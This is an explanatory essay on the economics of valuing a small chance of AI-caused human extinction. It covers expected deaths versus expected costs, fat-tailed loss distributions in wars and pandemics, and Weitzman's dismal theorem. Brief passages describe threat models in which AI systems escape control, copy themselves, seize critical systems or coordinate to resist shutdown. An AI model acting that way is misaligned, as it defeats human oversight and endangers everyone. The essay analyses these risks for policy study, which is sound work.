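# Valuing a small probability of human extinction from AI: expected costs and expected deaths

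## The decision and the two ways of counting

Artificial intelligence (AI) might, with some small probability, kill every human being. A government or company that takes this possibility seriously has to weigh it against the good that AI could do and against other uses of its money, so it needs to express a small chance of an enormous loss as a figure it can compare with others. Economists usually calculate an expected cost, which is the loss, in money or welfare, multiplied by its probability. A simpler alternative is the expected number of deaths, which is the number of people who would die multiplied by the same probability. The two calculations look similar and often lead to the same choice, but not always.

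AI could cause extinction in two main ways. First, someone could misuse it to make a pathogen. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an international group of experts who warned in April 2026 that AI is lowering the expertise this takes. Second, people could lose control of highly capable systems whose goals conflict with human survival. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025) describes how they might then take over critical systems and divert resources that people need to live.

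The economist Charles Jones has studied two versions of the decision. In a 2024 paper, he considered whether to build advanced AI at all. He asked how large a one-time risk of killing everyone people should accept if AI raised economic growth to 10% a year. In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025), he assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much society should spend on making it safer.

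Delay is a middle option that allows time for safety research and better evidence but forgoes the good the technology would have done in the meantime. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, calls this the "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act early may choose useless or even harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Waiting has a further drawback when the risk is extinction, because conclusive evidence would come too late to use.

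In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American policy research organisation the RAND Corporation, rejects the most drastic option, shutting AI development down. He argues that stopping makes sense only if people don't care much about the benefits of AI, and they plainly do. That is a fair point about what people want, but it can't settle the matter alone, because there is presumably some probability of extinction at which most people would give up the benefits, and Vermeer doesn't say what it is. In the Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026), Andrew Leigh, an Australian minister and economist, compares such a technology to a bridge that halves everyone's journey but has a tiny chance of collapsing with everyone on it. Whether to open the bridge depends on how small that chance is and how much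 the time saved is worth.

### What the probability is a probability of

Let p be the probability that AI causes human extinction within a stated period. The period matters because risk accumulates. If the risk in each of N equal periods is r, the total risk is 1 − (1 − r)^N, a formula the philosopher David Thorstad gives in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. At 1% a decade, the risk over a century is about 9.6%. So forecasts of 1% and nearly 10% may reflect the same view of the risk, applied to different periods.

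Extinction means the death of every human being, which is much harder to cause than even an unprecedented catastrophe. Vermeer's team at RAND examined whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They concluded that launching all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover eventually. The team thought a combination of pathogens could come close to killing everyone, but an AI would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves. The team analyzed scenarios without assigning probabilities, so their work supports treating extinction as harder to cause than catastrophe but doesn't show how much less likely it is.

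The pathogen that kills 99.99% of 8 billion people leaves about 800,000 survivors who could rebuild. Extinction kills them too, which raises the death count by only about 0.01% but rules out any recovery. Leigh uses this to distinguish extinction from the recessions, wars and pandemics that economists normally study, all of which allow some kind of recovery.

The expected number of deaths may also be no guide to the harm of permanent disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define this as people losing meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation, with no realistic way of getting it back. They distinguish it from extinction and from a collapse of civilisation from which survivors can never recover. They point out that disempowerment could happen to a population that stays large and materially prosperous. Nobody need die, so the expected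 number of deaths could be zero. The expected cost in welfare might be large or small, depending on how much weight the person calculating it gives to self-government relative to comfort.

They use "existential risk" for all of these outcomes together and "extinction risk" only for the death of everyone. The two are easy to confuse. An estimate of existential risk may be much higher than p, and multiplying it by the world's population counts some survivors as dead. Published estimates of p, or of something close to it, range from well under 1% to above 10%.

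### Expected costs, expected deaths and the value of safety

The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. A raffle ticket with a 1 in 100 chance of a $5,000 prize has an expected value of $50, although the buyer will receive either $5,000 or nothing. An expected cost is the same sum for losses. If a house that would cost $400,000 to rebuild has a 1 in 500 chance of burning down this year, the expected cost of fire is $800, and the owner can sensibly compare that with the yearly price of a sprinkler system.

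Expected deaths are calculated the same way as expected costs, with deaths in place of dollars. If a dam has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in any given year, and the flood would drown 10,000 people in the valley below, the dam causes one expected death a year, although in almost every year it kills nobody. For extinction alone, the sum has one term, p times the population. With 8 billion people alive and a p of 1%, that is 80 million expected deaths.

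The figure of 80 million expected deaths is slightly odd because, in the simplest case, AI kills either everyone or no one, and neither outcome involves 80 million deaths. It does put the risk on the same scale as a disease certain to kill 80 million people. But we can't tell whether the two are equally bad just by multiplying the probability by the number of deaths.

Money is an awkward unit for very large losses because a dollar matters more to someone who has few. Economists therefore convert consumption, roughly what a person spends on living in a year, into utility, a number for how well off the person is at that level of consumption. For example, if utility is 1 − 25,000/c, where c is yearly consumption in dollars, then it is 0 at $25,000 a year, 0.5 at $50,000, and about 0.67 at $75,000. The first extra $25,000 adds three times as much utility as the second.

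A coin toss between $25,000 and $75,000 a year would pay this person $50,000 on average, but its expected utility is one third, the same as that of a guaranteed $37,500. The person would therefore give up as much as $12,500 of average income to avoid the toss. This is called risk aversion, and it comes entirely from the way the curve flattens as people get richer. Jones uses a curve of the same shape in his calculations.

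The curve gets very steep as consumption falls. At $250 a year, utility on this formula is −99, and it falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. So the expected welfare loss from a disaster can be far larger, relative to that from a mild recession, than the dollar losses alone would suggest. A count of deaths has no such curve, because each death adds one to the total, whether it is the first or the eight-billionth.

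To include deaths in a calculation of cost, an analyst needs a way to convert lives into money. The usual rate is the value of a statistical life, which is what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, divided by the size of the reduction. Suppose 1,000 workers would each pay $10,000 to eliminate a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying at work. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Jones notes that American government agencies use a figure of about this size, or higher, when they set safety policy. As Leigh says in the Australian Treasury lecture, the figure is a way of valuing small reductions in risk, and hardly anyone would agree to certain death for $10 million.

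### Adding up the outcomes

Extinction is only one of the things that AI might bring about, and a full account has to include the rest. Write E for the event in question, here extinction. Then:

expected loss = P(E) × (average loss if E happens) + P(not E) × (average loss if E does not happen)

Sienicki and Sienicki state the first product alone, for a loss that is zero unless E occurs, and say that anyone who wants to include other losses must add them. People often omit this step. If p is 0.1%, there are 8 million expected deaths from extinction. If there is also a separate 2% chance of an AI-assisted pandemic that kills 50 million people and no one else, that adds another million, for a total of 9 million. A safety measure aimed only at extinction would not reduce the extra million, whereas better surveillance for new diseases might reduce both parts. Lives that AI saves, such as through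 new medicines, should be subtracted from this total, and delaying AI would postpone those benefits too.

The formula works equally well for deaths, dollars or units of welfare, but the average loss if E happens is much easier to specify for deaths. If everyone dies, the number of deaths is the size of the population, whatever the cause. The loss in money or welfare depends on what the analyst counts as lost, and Sienicki and Sienicki note that the formula doesn't supply an agreed value for humanity's future.

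Their version also requires the expected loss to be finite. The expected number of deaths among people now alive is always finite, because it can't exceed 8 billion. A finite expected loss of welfare has to be assumed, and the assumption may be false for a curve like the one above, which drops without limit near zero.

### Absolute and relative reductions

A policy that makes AI safer lowers p, and there are two ways to report the change. If p falls from 2% to 1.8%, the relative reduction is 10% of the original risk, and the absolute reduction is 0.2 percentage points, or 2 in 1,000. In Thorstad's notation, a relative reduction of f takes a risk r down to (1 − f)r, and an absolute reduction of f takes it down to r − f. Thorstad observes that people more commonly speak in relative terms. The two are easy to confuse, because "a 10% reduction" in a risk of 20% could leave 18% if it is relative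 or 10% if it is absolute.

The number of expected deaths a programme prevents depends on the absolute change in risk. Halving the risk removes 2.5 percentage points if p is 5%, but only 0.05 points if p is 0.1%, so it prevents fifty times as many expected deaths in the first case. A relative figure is therefore not much use without a value for p, which people disagree about. An absolute figure doesn't require a value for p, but it also doesn't show how ambitious the programme is. Lowering p by 0.05 points is a modest achievement if p starts at 5%, but it means halving the risk if p starts at 0.1%.

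### A $10 billion safety programme

Suppose that 8 billion people are alive and that a government can spend $10 billion on a programme that lowers p by one in a million. The reduction is absolute, so it removes one ten-thousandth of the risk if p was 1% (making it 0.9999%) and one part in 100,000 if p was 10%. The one-in-a-million figure is an assumption, not an estimate of what $10 billion would really buy. No one could check it afterwards, because a world with a p of 1% would look the same to the people living in it as one with a p of 0.9999%. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the programme has no effect on catastrophes with survivors and doesn't delay any benefits from AI.

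An official who counts deaths would multiply the change in p by the population, then ask how many deaths $10 billion could prevent if spent on hospitals or vaccines. An official who counts costs would ask what the change in p is worth, in money or in welfare, and approve the programme if the answer exceeded $10 billion. For the first official, the worst case is at most 8 billion deaths. The second has to decide how bad the worst case is and how quickly the probability of a loss shrinks as the loss gets larger.

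## What a fat tail does to an expected loss

For many everyday risks, very large losses are so rare that they barely affect the average loss. Most car accidents involve one or two cars, and an insurer who forgot about hundred-car pile-ups would still charge roughly the right premium. With wars, a few of the largest events cause most of the damage, and an average that leaves them out will be far too low. This is because, as losses get larger, their probability falls more slowly for wars than for car accidents.

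Suppose the chance of a loss greater than x is proportional to 1/x^α. Doubling x then divides that chance by 2^α, however large x already is. A distribution that behaves like this for large losses has a fat tail, and α is its tail index. A lower index means a fatter tail. If the index is 1, an event is half as likely to kill more than 2 million people as more than 1 million, and half as likely to kill more than 2 billion as more than 1 billion. With a thin tail, the probability falls much faster. If the chance of a loss greater than x is e^(−x), it is about 1 in 22,000 when x is 10 but 1 in 485 million when x is 20.

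Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, notes that "fat tail" has no generally accepted definition. Weitzman (2009), in *Some Basic Economics of Extreme Climate Change*, calls a tail fat if the distribution's moment generating function is infinite. This function is the average value of e^(tX), where X is the loss and t is a positive number. Because e^(tX) grows exponentially with the loss, its average is finite only if the probability of large losses falls at least exponentially with their size.

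Weitzman's definition is wider than power-law decay. It includes the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. The lognormal's tail eventually falls faster than any power of x, but more slowly than an exponential. Under his definition, every distribution with a maximum possible loss is thin-tailed, however likely that maximum is. Power-law decay is easier to calculate with, because one number describes the whole tail.

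### How much of the loss comes from the largest events

The simplest fat-tailed distribution is the Pareto distribution, which follows a power law exactly above some minimum loss m:

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α, for x of at least m

The corresponding probability density is αm^α/x^(α+1). To find the expected loss, we multiply each possible loss by its density and integrate from m upwards. If α is greater than 1, this gives:

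expected loss = αm/(α − 1)

If we start the integral at a larger loss L, we get only the part of the expected loss that comes from events above L, which is αm^α L^(1−α)/(α − 1). Dividing this by the whole expected loss gives:

share from events above L = (L/m)^(1−α)

Events at least 1,000 times the minimum size account for 1,000^(−0.6), or about 1.6%, of the expected loss if α is 1.6, and about half if α is 1.1. If α is 1 or less, the expected loss is infinite, because the contributions from larger and larger events add up without limit.

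Events of size between a and 10a contribute an amount proportional to a^(1−α) to the expected loss, so each tenfold increase in size multiplies the contribution by 10^(1−α). Larger events therefore contribute less than smaller ones when α is above 1, but more when α is below 1, even though they are rarer.

| Tail index | Events above 1,000 times the minimum | Their share of the expected loss | Change in contribution with each tenfold step in size |
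|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1 in 63,000 | 1.6% | falls by 75% |
| 1.1 | 1 in 2,000 | 50% | falls by 21% |
| 1.0 | 1 in 1,000 | no finite total | none |
| 0.6 | 1 in 63 | no finite total | rises by 151% |

In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, the economist Robin Hanson (2007) puts the index for earthquakes at about 1 when they are measured by energy. Earthquakes with energies between E and 2E release as much energy in total as those between E/2 and E, because they are half as common and twice as powerful. When earthquakes are measured by deaths, he puts the index at only 0.41, so most of the expected deaths come from the very deadliest earthquakes.

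When the tail index is only slightly above 1, the expected loss is finite but hard to estimate from past events. At an index of 1.1, half of the expected loss comes from the largest 1 in 2,000 events. A record of 100 past events has about a 95% chance of containing none of these, so the historical average will usually be much too low. The variance doesn't help either, because it is infinite for any index of 2 or below. *COVID-19* (2020) explains that the average of X^k is finite only if the tail index is greater than k.

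Nordhaus suggests a test for whether the tail matters to a decision. Suppose an official is deciding how far from a fault line people may build. She first plans for earthquakes with at least a 1% chance of happening each year, then repeats the analysis with cutoffs of 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. If the recommended distance stays at about 100 metres, she can ignore the tail. If it rises but eventually settles, the tail matters, and she needs to keep lowering the cutoff until it does. If it goes from 200 metres to 400 to 1,000 and never settles, there is no best policy. Nordhaus calls this last case "strong tail dominance".

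### What a ceiling does

The number of deaths can't exceed the population, so the expected number is finite even if the tail index is below 1 over the whole observed range. But the expected number then depends heavily on that limit.

Suppose that a type of disaster kills at least 100,000 people, that its tail index is 0.5, and that the power law holds until everyone is dead. The expected number of deaths per disaster is about 57 million with a population of 8 billion and about 80 million with a population of 16 billion. If the index were 1.6 instead, the expected number would be about 267,000 in both cases, because disasters that kill nearly everyone would be too rare to affect it much.

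In the example with an index of 0.5, about 1 disaster in 280 reaches the ceiling and kills everyone, and these disasters supply half of the expected deaths. That result depends on an assumption about how people die. Hanson considers two possibilities. Let S be the number of deaths that the power law would give if there were no limit, and T the population. With a hard ceiling, the actual number of deaths is whichever of S and T is smaller, so a disaster that is strong enough to kill almost everyone is nearly strong enough to kill everyone. With a soft ceiling, the number of deaths D is given by:

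1/D = 1/S + 1/T

Under this formula, a disaster with S equal to the population kills half of it, and one with S equal to 99 times the population kills 99%. People differ in where they live, what supplies they have stored and how well they resist disease, so killing each additional person requires a stronger disaster.

Using a power law roughly matched to deaths in wars, Hanson finds that a hard ceiling implies about a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an event that kills everyone. A soft ceiling implies about a 1 in 500,000 chance each year of an event that leaves fewer than 100 people alive, which he assumes is too few for the species to recover. The estimates differ by a factor of 500, although both start from the same record of wars. No one has data on disasters of this size, so we can't use the record to determine which ceiling is right.

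### Tail indices for wars and pandemics

Cirillo and Taleb (2015) made the best-known attempt to fit a power law to deaths while respecting the ceiling, in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*. They collected 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years, each with more than 3,000 deaths. They estimated a tail index between about 0.63 and 0.67, which would make the expected number of deaths infinite if there were no ceiling.

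Because a war can't kill more people than are alive, Cirillo and Taleb stretched the scale on which they measured deaths. With a population of 7.2 billion, the 73 million deaths of the Second World War stay almost the same on the stretched scale. A war that killed half of the population would count as about 5 billion deaths instead of 3.6 billion, one that killed 99% would count as about 33 billion, and one that killed everyone would count as infinitely many. The stretched figures have no maximum, so Cirillo and Taleb could fit an ordinary power-law tail to them. They then converted the fitted distribution back to real deaths and calculated its average, which they call the "shadow mean".

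For conflicts above 145,000 deaths, with each death toll scaled up to the 2015 world population, the shadow mean is 36.9 million deaths and the plain historical average is 17.7 million. The shadow mean is higher because it allows for wars larger than any that have happened, so it is only as reliable as that extrapolation. Raising the ceiling on a war's deaths from 7.2 billion to 9 billion raises the shadow mean to 40.4 million.

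The historical figures are also very uncertain. Historians put the deaths in the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China at about 13 million, but Cirillo and Taleb say the real number could be a tenth of that. Even so, when they repeatedly dropped up to 10% of the larger conflicts at random, the index stayed below 1 more than 99% of the time.

Other researchers have found similar values for wars. Many report the exponent of the probability density, which is the tail index plus 1. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), the density exponent for battle deaths between 1823 and 2003 is 1.53, so the tail index is 0.53. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) cites several studies whose results correspond to indices of about 0.5 to 0.7 for whole wars. For separate violent events within a war, the index is nearer 1.5, so the index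 depends partly on whether we count a war as one event or as thousands. Hanson gives an index of 1.4 for terrorist attacks, which suggests that small attacks account for more of the expected deaths than enormous ones.

A low fitted index doesn't prove that the underlying distribution is a power law. In *War Size Distribution*, González-Val (2014) reported strong support for a power law with an index always below 1, but a later version of the paper (González-Val, 2015) found only moderate support and couldn't reject a lognormal.

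The evidence on pandemics is weaker. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) applies the same method to 72 epidemics since 429 BC and finds a tail index of about 0.62. Only about 25 of the epidemics were large enough to use in the fit, and the reported standard error is consistent with an index from about 0.4 to 1.7. The paper's shadow mean for epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths is 20.1 million deaths, compared with a historical average of 13.9 million.

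Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalyzed the same epidemics and found that a lognormal distribution could explain them as well as a power law. The fitted power-law index also kept rising as he restricted the data to larger epidemics. He would expect this rise from a lognormal, whereas a true power law would give a stable index. Artificial epidemics he generated from a lognormal showed the same pattern.

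Corral points out that a lognormal always has a finite mean. But with the values he fits, the mean is about 25 million deaths, and more than half of it comes from impossible epidemics that kill more than 8 billion people. His lognormal therefore needs an upper limit almost as much as the power law does. The disagreement matters a lot for the theory of infinite means, but under both distributions a few enormous epidemics account for most of the expected deaths.

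### Whether AI risk has a fat tail

There is no comparable list of AI disasters to which anyone could fit a tail index, but we don't need one for extinction. Extinction is a single outcome with probability p and the maximum death toll, about 8 billion, rather than a point on a smooth curve of rising death tolls. A p of 1% adds 80 million expected deaths, whatever the shape of the distribution below that maximum. To match it, the much smaller disasters would together need an expected death toll of 80 million over the same period.

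The number of living people whom AI might kill has a thin tail by Weitzman's definition, because it has a maximum. This would be true even if p were 50%, so showing that AI risk is "thin-tailed" in this sense doesn't show that it is small. Expected deaths depend mainly on how large p is.

Extrapolating from a power law fitted to small AI accidents would underestimate p if a different mechanism causes the largest events. Risk researchers call an event a "dragon king" if such a mechanism makes it much larger than the smaller events would lead us to expect.

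AI could work this way. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* points out that AI systems can copy themselves, adapt quickly to new data and learn to coordinate, and may seek power. These traits matter little when an automated car crashes, and people can take the car off the road. But if capable systems spread copies of themselves and worked together to stop people from shutting them down, the damage could continue long after people noticed it. We would learn very little about how likely that is from a thousand car crashes.

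It's also easy to invoke a special mechanism without evidence. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, the sizes of wars are statistically indistinguishable from a power law, even with the two world wars included, though these might look like dragon kings. A change of mechanism can also make extreme events less likely. As a war grows, it becomes harder to organise, and the public may press harder for it to end.

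Vasco Grilo's *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* finds that the tail of the distribution of yearly conflict deaths between 1400 and 2000 falls much more steeply once deaths exceed about 0.1% of the world's population. He thinks this makes extinction through conflict astronomically unlikely unless there is extraordinary evidence to the contrary, and he notes that weapons also improved greatly over those six centuries. But his data needed heavy correction for missing deaths, and Peter Brecke, who compiled the original data, called his own estimate of how much was missing "not much better than a wild-assed guess".

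Grilo's evidence is a good reason not to extend a power law from ordinary wars to extinction. It's a weaker guide to AI, because no weapon used between 1400 and 2000 could copy itself or resist the people who built it. The dragon king argument is a reason not to infer a low p from a good safety record, but it doesn't give us a value for p. The case for a high p has to come from evidence about the mechanism, such as whether AI systems resist shutdown and whether they could win.

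### Where fat tails still matter

The tail index still matters for AI catastrophes that leave survivors. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI causes a disaster that kills at least 100,000 people but not everyone. With a tail index of 1.6, this adds about 2,700 expected deaths. With an index of 0.5, it adds about 280,000, roughly a hundred times as many. Both figures are far smaller than the 80 million expected deaths from a 1% chance of extinction. But if the chance of extinction is one in a million, it adds only 8,000 expected deaths, and the tail index of the smaller disasters determines whether extinction accounts for most of the total.

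Uncertainty about p can have a similar effect to a fat tail, because a few high estimates may determine the average. Suppose we trust ten analysts equally, and nine put p at 0.01% while the tenth puts it at 10%. The median estimate of 0.01% gives 800,000 expected deaths, while the average of about 1% gives about 81 million. Almost all of the 81 million comes from the tenth analyst's estimate. The average is the right figure for calculating expected deaths if we do trust all ten equally. But because p can't exceed 1, even extreme uncertainty about it can't make expected deaths infinite.

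Grilo fitted many types of distribution to the largest yearly death tolls from conflicts and used each to estimate the annual chance of extinction. The median estimate was zero, but the average was about 0.6%, because a few distributions gave much higher figures. He dismissed a figure of 5% a year as unrealistic, since at that rate humanity would have had almost no chance of surviving from 1400 to 2000. We can't reject high estimates for advanced AI this way, because we don't have a similarly long record of living with it.

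A fat tail can also matter when we measure losses in welfare. On the earlier curve, 1 − 25,000/c, the loss in utility has no upper limit, even though the loss in dollars can't exceed a person's total consumption. If a disaster divides the consumption of someone on $50,000 a year by R, utility falls by 0.5 × (R − 1). Cutting consumption to a tenth lowers utility by 4.5 units, and cutting it to a thousandth lowers utility by about 500.

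The loss therefore grows in proportion to R, and R has no maximum. If the chance that a disaster divides consumption by more than R is proportional to 1/R^α, the Pareto results apply again, with R in place of deaths. The expected loss of utility is finite if α is greater than 1 and infinite otherwise. With a gentler utility curve, such as the logarithm of consumption, the loss grows only as the logarithm of R, and the expected loss is finite for any positive α. Nordhaus points out that a fat tail produces an infinite expected loss only if the utility curve also falls steeply enough as consumption approaches zero. Weitzman's dismal theorem depends on both conditions.

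## Weitzman's dismal theorem and the objections to it

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) showed that, under assumptions economists often make, there is no upper limit on how much people should give up today to protect a future that might turn out disastrously poor. He called this result the dismal theorem. He was writing about climate change, but the mathematics is not specific to it, so the theorem could in principle apply to AI.

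### The argument step by step

Weitzman compares the present with a future about two centuries away. He sets consumption today at 1, and future consumption, after subtracting all the damage from climate change, is an unknown number C. If C is 0.5, people will consume half as much as they do now.

He assumes constant relative risk aversion, which means that people dislike a given proportional loss equally at every level of consumption. The value of a little extra consumption, which economists call marginal utility, is then C^(−η), where η is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. A common value for η is 2. An extra dollar is then worth 4 times as much to someone whose consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much to someone who has lost 99% of it. (The earlier curve, 1 − 25,000/c, also has a coefficient of 2.)

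The theorem is about expected marginal utility, which is the average of C^(−η) over all possible futures. Apart from a discount for the delay, this average is the amount of present consumption worth giving up to guarantee one more unit of consumption in the future.

Let Y be the natural logarithm of C, so that Y = 0 means no change in consumption and Y = −5 means a fall to 0.7% of today's level. If Y follows a bell curve and we know its spread, s, very low values of C are so unlikely that the average is finite. With a mean of 0, a spread of 1 and η = 2, the average is about 7.4.

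But we don't know the spread, s, so we have to estimate it from a limited number of observations, which stand in for the findings of scientific studies in Weitzman's model. He begins with a prior, a description of our beliefs before seeing any data, in which the probability density of s is proportional to a power of 1/s. He chooses this form because it doesn't depend on the units of measurement. The data make large values of s very unlikely but never rule them out.

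To predict Y, we average the bell curves for all possible values of s. The result is Student's t-distribution, which looks much like a bell curve in the middle but has power-law tails. More data make the tails thinner, but no finite amount removes the power law.

Suppose ten observations of Y have a standard deviation of 1 around a known mean of 0, and the prior is proportional to 1/s. The table compares the chance of very low consumption under the resulting distribution with the chance under a bell curve whose standard deviation is known to be 1.

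| Future consumption as a share of today's | Value of an extra unit (η = 2) | Chance of falling below this level, spread known | Chance, spread estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 22,000 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 3,700 |
| 0.0045% | 485 million | about 1 in 10^23 | 1 in 1.3 million |

If we know the spread, the chance multiplied by the value falls from about 0.006 in the first row to almost nothing in the second. If we have to estimate the spread, the product rises from about 6 to nearly 400, because the value of an extra unit grows exponentially as Y falls, while the chance shrinks only as a power of Y. For any positive η, the exponential growth eventually outweighs the decline in the chance, so the expected marginal utility is infinite.

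With 100 observations instead of ten, the contributions from lower and lower consumption shrink until consumption is about 1 part in 10^21 of today's, and only then start to grow. At that level, someone who now lives on $50,000 a year would live on far less than a trillionth of a cent. People would starve long before consumption fell that far, so the model needs to account for what happens when they are too poor to survive.

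### The value of a statistical civilization

Weitzman deals with this by adding a consumption floor, D, below which people die. He sets the utility of being dead at zero. For η = 2, the utility of someone alive with consumption C is then 1/D − 1/C, which is zero at the floor and rises with consumption.

He finds D from a version of the value of a statistical life, λ, measured in units of today's consumption. In the model, λ equals the utility of being alive at today's consumption divided by today's marginal utility. For η = 2, this gives:

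λ = 1/D − 1, so D = 1/(1 + λ)

If a statistical life is worth about 100 years of consumption (λ ≈ 100), the floor on consumption is about 1% of today's level. But the decision affects everyone at once, so Weitzman thinks λ should represent something closer to the "value of statistical civilization as we know it", which is presumably much higher. If λ is 1,000, the floor is about 0.1%.

In the theorem's final form, expected marginal utility grows without limit as λ rises and the floor drops towards zero, for any fixed amount of data. If we instead fix the floor, expected marginal utility converges to its true, finite value as we collect more data. So the tail matters most when we know little and the floor is very low.

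The right value of λ is hard to determine. Frank (2017), in *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor*, asks whether we can legitimately infer it from the risks people accept in their own lives, and whether a civilization is worth more than the sum of the lives in it. At best, Weitzman hopes for an estimate accurate to within a factor of about ten.

### A simple version

We can see how much depends on the floor by applying a power law directly to consumption, as Nordhaus does. Suppose the chance that consumption falls below a fraction x of today's level is x^k. If k is 1, there is a 1% chance that consumption falls below 1% of today's level. The probability density is kx^(k−1), and multiplying it by the marginal utility x^(−η) and integrating from 0 to 1 gives:

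expected marginal utility = k/(k − η) if k is greater than η, and infinity otherwise

With η = 2, expected marginal utility is 3 if k is 3, but infinite if k is 1. A floor D on consumption makes the k = 1 case finite. If everything below the floor is left out, the integral from D to 1 is 1/D − 1, which is about 100 for a floor of 1% and about 10,000 for a floor of 0.01%. In his theorem, Weitzman instead counts consumption below the floor as if it were at the floor, which roughly doubles both figures.

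| Floor | k = 1, leaving out outcomes below the floor | k = 1, counting them at the floor | k = 3, counting them at the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 199 | 2.98 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 1,999 | 2.998 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 19,999 | 2.9998 |

The floor hardly matters when k is 3, but it determines the answer when k is 1. In that case, two analysts who agree on all the evidence could reach answers that differ by a factor of 100 because one thinks people can survive on 1% of today's consumption and the other thinks 0.01%.

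The total loss can be finite even when marginal utility is infinite, meaning that the first extra unit of guaranteed consumption is infinitely valuable. This happens with η = 2 and k = 1.5, for example, because expected utility is finite whenever k is greater than η − 1. The original theorem has no such case when η is above 1, because its power law applies to the logarithm of consumption, which makes the tail far fatter than a power law in consumption itself. Nordhaus points out that applying the power law to the logarithm is another substantial assumption.

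### Are the assumptions too special?

Nordhaus objects that the theorem supposes scientists start from ignorance and learn only by drawing random samples. They also use physics, theory and expert judgement, which may put an upper limit on the uncertain quantity. For the climate, he used records from Antarctic ice to argue that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would cause at most about 12°C of warming. If the uncertain quantity has a limit, expected marginal utility can be finite.

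In *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, Millner (2013) agrees that physics may limit how much the world can warm by a given date, but replies that a limit on temperature doesn't limit the damage. The usual formulas for climate damage leave people with something to consume even when the average temperature reaches the boiling point of blood. If consumption would fall to zero at some temperature we might reach, the expected loss is again infinite for any η of 1 or more. Any positive probability of zero consumption is enough for this, even without a fat tail.

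Millner also questions the choice of prior. The principle of maximum entropy, another standard way to represent ignorance, gives a prior that falls exponentially as s increases, and he says this makes the tail of the prediction thin. The tail does then fall faster than any power, but expected marginal utility is still infinite if Y follows a bell curve for each s. With η = 2, the average marginal utility for a given s is proportional to e^(2s²), which grows faster than an exponential prior shrinks. A firm upper limit on s would make the expectation finite, but someone would have to justify that limit.

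The history of economic disasters gives some support to Nordhaus. He looked at declines in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Declines of more than half made up 1.1% of his observations. The power k was about 4.2 for declines above 15%, and about 2.4 for declines above 70%. Both are above 2, so expected marginal utility would be finite if η is 2.

The estimate for the largest declines is much less reassuring than the other. Its standard error is 0.75, so k could easily be below 2, and the most extreme observations all come from Liberia. Every country in the data could also trade with, or get aid from, a functioning outside world. A global disaster would remove that help, so data on national disasters may make the tail look thinner than it is.

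### Does the theorem tell us what to do?

Nordhaus notes that the theorem contains no policies. A government can choose which policies to adopt, but not whether the future is uncertain. If an asteroid might destroy the world and nothing could stop it, the expected loss could be infinite without affecting any decision.

Other economists, whose work Millner reviews, add that an infinite value for the first unit of saving doesn't imply that we should save everything. The first unit is infinitely valuable because it removes the possibility of having nothing, but the value of saving more drops quickly. Suppose we could store 5% of today's consumption and be certain it would reach people in the future. Their consumption could then never fall below 5% of today's level, and with η = 2 an extra unit would be worth at most 400 times as much to them as to us.

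Millner replies that this depends on the word "certain". Cutting emissions makes a disaster less likely, but it doesn't guarantee anyone a minimum income. He therefore considers policies that only change the probabilities. Suppose that for large amounts of warming T, the probability density falls as T^(−g) and consumption falls as T^(−γ). The expected benefit of cutting emissions further is finite only if:

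g > 1 + γ(η − 1)

One well-known model of the climate's response has g = 2, and one of Nordhaus's economic models has γ = 2. With these values, the benefit is finite only if η is below 1.5. If γ is 6.7, as Weitzman estimated in a later paper, η has to be below about 1.15. With the usual η of 2, the benefit is infinite in both cases, so adding policies to the theorem doesn't necessarily remove the problem. If no affordable policy makes the tail thin enough, the calculation implies that we should spend everything.

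### Changing the utility function

A recommendation to spend everything suggests that we are valuing disasters wrongly. Nordhaus imagines an asteroid that might hit the Earth and that we could deflect for $10 trillion. If utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, we should pay even when the probability of a collision is 10^(−1,000,000). No society behaves like this, and it's hard to believe that one should.

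The floor prevents this result. If λ is 1,000 and the probability of everyone's death is 10^(−10), people should pay about one ten-millionth of their consumption to remove the risk. With a finite λ, the payment shrinks in proportion to the probability once the probability is small.

The economist Robert Pindyck, who took part in a 2011 debate with Nordhaus and Weitzman, put a limit on marginal utility instead. According to Millner, Pindyck found that a fat-tailed distribution may then be preferable to a thin-tailed one, depending on where the limit is. A thin-tailed risk can therefore sometimes justify more spending than a fat-tailed one.

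For example, suppose η = 2 and there are two risks. The first is a 5% chance of losing 80% of consumption, which is thin-tailed because the loss can't be any larger. Its expected marginal utility is 2.2. The second is a 1% chance of a disaster whose severity follows the simple version above with k = 1. If marginal utility can't exceed 100, the second risk's expected marginal utility is about 1.2, so protection against the first is worth more. If the limit is 10,000, it is about 3, and protection against the second is worth more. So we can't conclude that a risk deserves more money just because it has a fat tail.

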